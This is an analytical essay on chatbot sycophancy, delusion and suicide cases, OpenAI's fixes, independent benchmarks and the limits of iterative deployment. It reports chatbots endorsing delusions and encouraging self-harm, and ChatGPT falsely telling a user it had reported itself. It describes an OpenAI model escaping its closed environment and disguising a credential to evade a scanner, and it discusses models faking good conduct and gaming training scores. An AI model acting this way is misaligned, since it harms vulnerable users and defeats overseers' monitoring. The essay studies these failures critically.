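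OpenAI's estimates from real conversations don't rely on hand-picked cases, and they still show failures falling by about two-thirds or more. They are probably the company's best figures, though they depend on its ability to find rare conversations among hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI published the size of the fall but not the starting rate, so outsiders can't work out how many bad replies remained.

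Even after these discounts, the improvement was strikingly fast. OpenAI released the two versions seven weeks apart, on 15 August and 3 October. It had already mentioned work on better tests of emotional distress when it launched GPT-5, so some of the work began before the Raines sued. But the company evidently knew how to reduce these failures once it measured them, with little loss in the model's other abilities. On a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 per cent. Most of the delay came earlier, as OpenAI's leaders had received the strange emails from enthralled users in March 2025, at least six months before the update.

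### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

The August and October scores in the table are both for versions of GPT-5. For GPT-4o, OpenAI chose a simpler remedy and withdrew the model when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI (2026) described the same preference more favorably, saying that these users liked GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" and needed more time to move their work elsewhere.

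OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 171 days after the Raines sued. Routing sensitive conversations to another model should have reduced the danger until then, but only when the system flagged them. It might not have flagged a conversation like Allan Brooks's, about a theory of numbers, for days.

By late January only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, that is 800,000 people, and those who stay with an old model for its warmth are probably more attached to it than most. TechRadar reported that they protested again when OpenAI announced the retirement. Some began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI had kept the model available to outside developers, so another company's app could still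 run on it (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

OpenAI said feedback from the protests also shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. It also promised to reduce needless refusals and preachy replies. These requests are reasonable, but training on users' approval is also a likely cause of the original fault, so OpenAI risked gradually undoing its own correction.

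### Independent tests of later models

The errors had not been corrected by the time of GPT-5.4, judging by DelusionEval, a test that replays harmed users' conversations. Moore and colleagues published overall rates of delusional behaviour and separate rates for each kind of reply, including how often a model endorsed a delusion and how often it discouraged self-harm when a user had expressed suicidal thoughts.

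| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

In a study that OpenAI and Google helped to fund, GPT-5.4 hardly ever endorsed a delusion, and it discouraged self-harm more than twice as often as GPT-4o. The improvement is probably real despite the funding, because Google's models did poorly and the raw material came from users whom chatbots had harmed. Progress on flattery was less complete. GPT-5.4 was sycophantic in about 21 per cent of its replies, roughly the same as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released before GPT-4o.

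The table also shows that GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the earlier GPT-4 Turbo, so a developer that ran this test on each new model would have noticed the increase. OpenAI's correction did not help people using other companies' products. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, endorsed delusions almost as often as GPT-4o, and Grok 4.20 did so far more often.

OpenAI reported that its October 2025 models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 got worse as they added earlier messages, which suggests that the problem had shrunk but not disappeared. Both results can be true because OpenAI's published comparison covered requests for self-harm instructions, a narrower danger than a shared delusion.

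*LLM Spirals of Delusion* gives reason to distrust the common practice of testing models through the API, the connection meant for software developers, rather than the app. A team based mainly at Princeton University ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another AI model playing a user drawn to conspiracy theories or grand ideas. Half the conversations ran in the ChatGPT app, with research assistants copying in the messages by hand, and the rest ran through the API. In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-4o looked nearly twice as bad through the API as it did in the app, while GPT-5 looked slightly better through the API. When the researchers tested the same API version two months apart, its behaviour reversed, so an outside test can go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing.

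The most recent results on suicide and self-harm look excellent or poor depending on which skill is measured. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in conversations of up to 20 turns with 200 simulated patients, some of them at risk of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drug misuse. The researchers kept the materials secret so that developers could not train on them. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement, which includes responding properly to a risk. It was 79.9 for exploring the risk, which means asking the questions a clinician would need answered, and the weakest setup scored 22.1 on this. The top models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, did well on both.

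*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, gave potentially harmful replies to between 18 and 52 per cent of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support, did so for 6.2 per cent. Most of the models in *Beyond Simulations* are older than the best performers on K-Bench, which may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results. The tests also reward different behaviour. A model can comfort a distressed patient properly and still give dangerous information to someone who asks for it, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam.

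Neither test comes near the length of his conversations. Companies have also released newer models since.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically places users in it if they give an age in that range or its software estimates that they are under 18. The chatbot is not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive notifications in "limited high-risk situations", which now include some related to eating disorders. The company has begun publishing the results of tests designed for under-18s. It acknowledges that its automatic systems can make mistakes, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT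 for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

Researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but it sent no parental alerts when testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Some protections had worsened since the launch. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) quotes Tom Siegel, who led the testing, advising teenagers not to use the product.

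OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). That may be true of the alerts if they depend on signs that build up over weeks, since a new account has no history. But parents who link a new account would expect an alert if their child wrote openly about suicide. Telling Adam's parents would have been the step most likely to help him, so a failure of the alerts matters more than most of the other faults.

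Bot Mutiny also reports that the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to keep people talking, but still invited testers to stay in the conversation, even when they posed as teenagers in crisis. This may be deliberate, since OpenAI wants ChatGPT to keep suicidal users company rather than cut them off. A tester who sees "let's keep talking" can't easily tell whether OpenAI included it to protect the user or to prolong the session.

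### Do the complaints concern current models?

Most of the best-known lawsuits against OpenAI concern GPT-4o, which ChatGPT no longer offers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, the states' suits of October 2026 may rest entirely on events before ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI answered them by pointing to age-specific protections that many competing products lack. Kentucky's most serious examples from Character.AI date from 2025, before the company restricted minors' chats.

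Mathias Habib allegedly asked ChatGPT in late March 2026 whether he should kill himself. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February and GPT-5.1 on 11 March, so if he was using ChatGPT itself, a later model must have answered him. If his father's account is accurate, that model failed on a direct question about suicide about six months after OpenAI's main correction. The case weakens the defence that the lawsuits describe only a retired product. However, one case can't show how often later models fail, and GPT-5.4's results suggest that they fail less often than GPT-4o did.

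The small number of complaints about current models is weak evidence that they are safe, because complaints come late. If lawsuits took as long as they did in the Peralta, Setzer and Raine cases, most families harmed by a model released in autumn 2026 would sue in 2027 or 2028, by which time its developer might well have replaced it.

### Outside pressure and reporting duties

When Character Technologies announced its ban on open-ended chat for teenagers, it cited news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. The Federal Trade Commission had opened its inquiry into chatbots and children the month before, and several families were suing. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these pressures mattered most. But Garcia's suit alone was evidently not enough, since the ban took effect 13 months after she sued and only two or three months after the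 Peralta suit and the inquiry began.

OpenAI presented its October 2025 update as part of work already under way. The timing is consistent with that, but newspapers had been reporting on delusional users since June, so the work could have been a response to the press even if it was not a response to the Raines. Some of the official pressure came too late to explain either company's main change. The demand by 42 US states for safeguards against sycophancy and "delusional outputs", which Moore and colleagues mention, came in December 2025.

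Lawsuits and news reports can expose a harm only after someone has found it. Requiring companies to report incidents could in principle reveal cases sooner. The delay between death and lawsuit was no shorter in the latest of the deaths. Mathias's father sued more than five months after his son died, compared with four and a half months in Adam's case.

Much depends on what triggers the duty to report. The rules on catastrophic risk set a threshold of more than 50 deaths, so they would probably never cover a single suicide. A duty to report known deaths would also miss many cases, because when a user dies, the company sees only that the messages stop. The police or a coroner may know about the death without having read the conversation. A more useful trigger would be something the company can observe, such as repeated signs of suicidal intent followed by replies that break its own rules. The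 company would then have to report the fault even if it didn't know what had happened to the user.

Regular review of real conversations could supply such reports. *Beyond Simulations* describes an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash. Clinicians found three conversations about self-injury, out of 800, that lacked a crisis response, and none about suicide risk that lacked crisis resources. They also reviewed 600 conversations chosen at random. Random samples of that size would reveal common faults but miss rare ones, so a company would also need to search for the conversations most likely to contain failures.

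## Do the cases refute the claim that errors show themselves at low stakes?

In September 2025 Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee that Altman had talked, on the day Adam died, about getting feedback on AI systems while the stakes are relatively low, and he asked, "low stakes for who?"

Whether the cases refute the claim that errors show themselves at low stakes depends on whether the stakes must be low for the user or for society. If they must be low for the user, the claim fails as soon as a value error contributes to a death before anyone has corrected it, so the cases seriously damage it. If they need only be low for society, the claim can survive many such deaths, provided that people learn from them and remove the fault, but it then offers little reassurance about more capable systems.

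### The argument, premise by premise

The claim holds only if an error becomes visible early, someone who can correct it notices before it does grave harm, and the correction lasts.

Sycophancy did appear early in one sense, since ChatGPT flattered people about trivial things long before anyone sued. But the stakes of a conversation depend on the user as well as the system. GPT-J, the model behind Eliza, was far weaker than the ChatGPT of 2025, and it still told a despairing man that his wife and children were dead. Developers can release weak systems first, but they can't ensure that only people who are well use them. By OpenAI's estimate, about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, an average of at least 170,000 a day. That many people in crisis would use a new default model on its first day, before its developer had learned anything from the release.

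Relatives found the gravest harms, usually by opening a phone, even though the companies had the conversations on their systems. OpenAI's leaders got a milder sign in March 2025, when enthralled users emailed them. Adam died within weeks of those emails, so even a prompt investigation might have come too late for him. The correction is also incomplete, since some competitors' 2026 models still often endorsed delusions in tests by Moore and colleagues.

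One counterexample refutes only a claim that allows no exceptions, and OpenAI doesn't make such a claim. In its review of the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot what they miss. A defender can therefore say that errors usually show themselves in time, and the lawsuits can't disprove this because they concern only errors that weren't caught in time. But a safety plan that usually catches errors in time is still a poor one if the errors it misses are the ones that kill people.

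The other weak point is causation. Allan Brooks's case is the clearest example of an unintended value error, but he recovered his judgement after three weeks. The deaths are more serious, and the excerpts make it plausible that a chatbot's tendencies made at least one of them more likely, but no court has found that they did.

### Are the deaths the early warning?

A defender of iterative deployment can accept that the harm was terrible for the families and still say that the method worked, because society survived, learned of the fault and began to correct it while chatbots could do little more than talk.

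Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a version of this argument days after the Raines sued. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, he calls liability lawsuits the legal counterpart of iterative deployment, since courts deal with harms that have happened and leave others to speculate about future ones. He points out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the best-known AI bills in Colorado and California mention sycophancy. Legislators had worried far more about AI manipulating elections, though he saw very few examples of it. Ball includes his own writing in the criticism. He concludes that people won't design good rules for AI from the top down but will have to discover them, partly by resolving cases like Adam's.

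A death only serves as a warning if somebody acts on it, though, and the industry seems to have learned very little from the first well-publicised case. Pierre's story, published in March 2023, described a chatbot that agreed with a suicidal man until he died. Sewell Setzer died eleven months after it appeared and Adam Raine two years after, both having used other companies' products. Ball is still right that a company can learn something from a lawsuit, since OpenAI updated its model within weeks of the Raines' suit.

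Drug trials also expose some people to risk for the benefit of others, but researchers first tell participants what might go wrong and ask for their consent. They record adverse events as they occur, and an independent committee can stop the trial. If releasing a chatbot is an experiment from which society learns, the people most likely to be hurt by it had not agreed to take part. Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it, while his parents still believed it was a study tool. Nobody was recording adverse events, since OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

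The social reading also has a logical problem, because if every harm that society survives counts as low stakes, then every disaster that doesn't end society confirms the claim. In his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth anticipates a similar objection, that organisations hide their problems all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that killing everyone was hard with twentieth-century technology. Survival so far shows that the mistakes were small enough to survive, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone found them in time.

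### How many cases has nobody found?

The early-warning argument is stronger if most cases are known. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a newsletter article from mid-2025, said that such delusions had affected very few people "as far as anyone knows". It also quoted Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, who considers troubling cases rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems. By November 2025, the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

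These are cases that left a chat log and a person willing to show it to someone. Biologists who want to count fish in a lake, without catching them all, catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could in principle be used on newspaper reports. If one newsroom finds n₁ cases, another finds n₂, and m cases appear on both lists, the total is roughly

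N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two newsrooms each find 50 cases and have five in common. The estimated total would be about 500. If they had only two in common, it would be 1,250.

The overlap between real reports seems to have been small. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, compared the early press coverage for an online supplement, *AI-Induced Psychosis*. They found that different publications mostly wrote about different people, which suggests that there were many more cases than any newsroom found. The overlap can't be used to estimate how many, because the formula assumes that the two searches are independent, and reporters prefer people whom no competitor has interviewed. The method also covers only cases that a reporter could have found, which excludes a man who still believes his chatbot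 is a god and a teenager whose parents never unlocked the phone.

### Did the response fail, rather than discovery?

Another defence is that people knew about sycophancy long before the deaths, so the error was visible and the companies merely responded badly. The evidence supports the first part, that people knew. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher warned in 2021 of AI systems that would pursue human approval above everything else. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 study in which Anthropic found that models trained to predict human preferences often favour a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. OpenAI staff had also discussed the problem before the April update.

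Chatbots were already known to flatter people, but the people deciding on releases did not know the worst of what that flattery could do. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Gretchen Krueger at OpenAI and Søren Østergaard in Denmark had foreseen some of the consequences, but neither could decide what ChatGPT would do. The failure was therefore partly one of discovery and partly one of response.

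Even if only OpenAI's response was at fault, the defence concedes too much. People rely on the low-stakes discovery claim to judge whether they will be safe, and an error that everyone can see but nobody corrects is as dangerous as a hidden one. One could reply that a better-run company would have acted sooner, so OpenAI's mistakes should not count against the claim. Whether that reply works depends on why OpenAI responded poorly.

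In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he thought OpenAI's release process was close to a "five alarm fire", because the company had no test for a likely failure and then overrode the experts who sensed it. He also quotes John Pressman, who argued that outsiders couldn't tell whether developers were being foolish or were already taking every reasonable step. Pressman called the second possibility the bad news, because companies can fix carelessness, but preventing errors that careful companies still make would require a better method that perhaps nobody has.

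Having the right test seems to help, but some evidence suggests it isn't enough. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy years before OpenAI did, yet Claude Opus 4 answered excerpts of Brooks's conversation much as ChatGPT had, and the later Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions about ten times as often as GPT-5.4.

Commercial pressure also seems to weaken the response, and this would affect careful companies too. In mid-October 2025, days after the update that reduced harmful replies, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let ChatGPT be more of a friend again. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that month that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been fiercer. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end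 of the year. OpenAI says it tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful to them. That may well be true, but people also return to a chatbot they have come to depend on, and a count of returning users would include both groups.

### The error that OpenAI caught in time

The best support for the claim that errors show up at low stakes comes from a different kind of system, a long-running model. OpenAI found its faults during limited use by staff and described them in July 2026. The model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. Its persistence made it useful for such problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted.

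In one run, staff told the model to share results only inside the company. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its closed computing environment and posted the results on a public website, as the benchmark's rules required. In another run, it disguised a credential to get past an automatic scanner, and stated this purpose in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

OpenAI paused access. It had been checking actions one at a time, and concluded that a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would approve. Its new monitor therefore reviews the whole session and can halt it and alert the user. The company also found that the model was failing to retain its instructions during long runs, and training it to retain them improved its behavior.

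OpenAI credits iterative deployment, which seems right in this instance because the people who could correct the fault noticed it before it caused much damage.

OpenAI's handling of chatbots looks worse by comparison. Conversations that reinforce delusions can also go wrong through a series of replies that each look harmless, but it was for its staff's model that OpenAI built a monitor of whole sessions within weeks or months of seeing the trouble. Its employees wanted that model to stay within its limits, so they had good reason to object when it didn't, whereas Brooks was pleased with what ChatGPT told him for most of three weeks. The model's unwanted actions also left traces in computer systems that engineers already watched, while the effects of the chats appeared in users' homes and family arguments. A months-long staff trial of GPT-4o under the same arrangements would probably not have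 included a suicidal 16-year-old.

Forgetting an instruction also shows a lack of skill, so part of the fault was not a value error. The disguised credential is better evidence of a value error, because the model had evidently registered the restriction and prioritised finishing the task.

OpenAI also didn't catch everything before it had an effect outside the company. It quickly withdrew the public post, but other entrants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it. Several later record-breaking entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did no damage because it only revealed a way to train small language models, but OpenAI could not take it back, and could not have taken back something dangerous either.

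The episode shows that a developer can discover some value errors while the stakes are low, even for an individual, when a few informed people use the system under close watch. It doesn't show how often this works, because OpenAI chose to publish the story, and a company has less reason to report an error it found too late.

### Would errors in stronger systems be easier to find?

One might argue that if developers were slow to find these errors, they will be slower with more capable systems. In some ways the chatbot errors were easy to detect. As far as anyone knows, no chatbot was trying to deceive its developer. ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had reported itself to OpenAI, but it said this to a user, and the company could read the conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the models showed no strategy for causing as much psychosis as possible. The transcripts also survived word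 for word, and the fault was usually plain once somebody read them.

In other ways, the harm in these cases was hard to detect. It was private and rare, victims often welcomed it, and companies had not been looking for it. An AI system that runs a warehouse or a company's accounts would leave records that many people check, and its mistakes would cost money. Larger effects would attract more attention. Developers can also use capable models to read far more logs than any human team could. The delay in the chatbot cases is therefore not a reliable guide to the delay elsewhere, which could be longer or shorter.

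Wentworth gives a reason to doubt that bigger effects are always easier to see. Leaded petrol solved a real engineering problem, and its worst effects appeared only after decades of use across whole populations. He observes that dead bodies draw attention, but lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, which is much harder to notice. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train AI on people's aspirations rather than their flaws, makes a similar point about sycophancy. If a chatbot leans towards telling people what they want to hear in 1 per cent of its exchanges, a billion exchanges a day would contain ten million such answers. Hardly any would lead to a lawsuit, though together they could leave the public worse informed. The paper also compares a chatbot that praises a bad business plan with an agent that carries it out, which could do serious harm even when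 nobody is in crisis.

Altman also expects the stakes to rise. In the TED conversation, published in The Singju Post's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety and Power* (2025), he said that systems able to act for themselves would bring a whole new category of things to learn. He called AI that moves around the internet the most consequential safety challenge so far. He argues that iterative deployment will have given developers practice by the time the stakes are higher.

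Wentworth's deeper worry is that developers may learn from the practice to hide problems from themselves. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's screen. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, which does nothing for customers. He argues that training on human ratings can have the same effect, because it removes only the faults that raters recognise. The April 2025 episode partly fits this pattern, since OpenAI replaced a version whose flattery was absurd with an earlier one whose flattery was easier to believe.

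Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in August 2025 that the same thing would happen with delusions. They expected companies to reduce the delusions eventually, without removing whatever in the model produced them, and then run into some other odd behaviour. They think this could go on until a model is capable enough to fake good conduct so that its developers release it. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that ChatGPT could explain why one shouldn't flatter a person on the edge of psychosis, yet flattered such people anyway. They compare it to a man who gives the same explanation and then flatters his fragile friends, and argue that nobody should give such a man great power, however helpful he is to everyone else.

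Later events fit their forecast fairly well. In Moore and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 hardly ever endorsed a delusion but was still about as sycophantic as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI seems to have corrected the dangerous behavior much more than the underlying sycophancy. However, the figures would look the same if OpenAI had set out to fix the most harmful cases first. The improvement also appeared in real users' chats collected by outside researchers, so OpenAI had done more than train its model to pass its own tests. Nothing in these results suggests that a model was faking.

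Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training on human ratings, makes the main argument on the other side. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts Yudkowsky's view that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time a failure would be irrecoverable. But he denies that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. The chatbot cases give him considerable support. Because of them, developers now test long conversations, measure emotional reliance and ask clinicians what a good reply looks like, none of which was part of OpenAI's release process when it launched GPT-4o.

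How much of this learning will carry over is still disputed. Advice on how to answer a deluded user may not help with a model that edits its own monitoring software. More general lessons, such as looking at whole sessions and distrusting users' approval, might help. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 reply to Wentworth, examines whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully iterate towards one that fully does. The essay is fairly sympathetic to this approach, but still argues that trying to build a superintelligence that way would be reckless and would probably fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) works out mathematically when an agent with catastrophic values could pass an imperfect alignment procedure. Its results concern simplified models, and the chatbot cases can't confirm or refute them.

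### Plans that depend on correction after release

A plan to correct an AI after release assumes that the developer can withdraw it. At TED, Chris Anderson pressed Altman on having the means to shut things down quickly, and Altman agreed that this was important. OpenAI showed that it has the technical means when it replaced the April 2025 update within five days of starting to release it.

GPT-4o's popularity made it hard to withdraw. OpenAI tried to retire the model in August, but *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that a backlash from users made the company partly reverse course within 24 hours. Raine later asked in Senate testimony that OpenAI either guarantee ChatGPT was safe or take GPT-4o off the market that day. The model remained in ChatGPT for another 150 days. The users who objected in August had lost only a chatbot they liked. Hospitals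 and businesses that had built their work around an AI system would have better reasons to resist losing it, so correction may become harder as systems become more useful, even if detection improves.

The cases therefore favour looking for errors before a wide release and blocking the release even on weak evidence. After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when it couldn't measure them exactly. Mowshowitz wanted the company to go further by letting expert testers veto a release unless someone persuades them otherwise, testing every rule in its Model Spec, and searching for failures that nobody has thought to test for. He doubts that even these measures would be enough for a superintelligence.

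Ball would add technical standards for how a chatbot should treat children and people in distress, which courts could use to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. He also raises the case of someone running an openly available model on a home computer, which no plan for later correction handles well. The developer can't see the conversation or recall the copy if it learns of a fault, and it may not even find out that anyone used the model.

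A correction can introduce an error. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines a method that trains a model to give answers consistent with one another, without human labels. The researchers applied it to models in which they had planted faults. It suppressed some faults, such as a habit of gaming the scores used in training, but strengthened sycophancy. They advise developers to reduce sycophancy before using the method and to test the model again afterwards. Planted faults may behave differently from natural ones, so the result justifies testing but does not prove that the same thing happens in commercial chatbots.

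Some developers also hope that AI systems will do the research needed to correct errors and make their successors safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how this could fail even if no system sabotages the research. The AI systems might find no solution, but people would at least know that. Or they might produce convincing work with a critical mistake that neither people nor machines notice, and developers would release the next system wrongly believing it was safe. This would be more likely if the AI systems doing the research had learned to please their users, because they would tend to tell developers that their corrections had worked.
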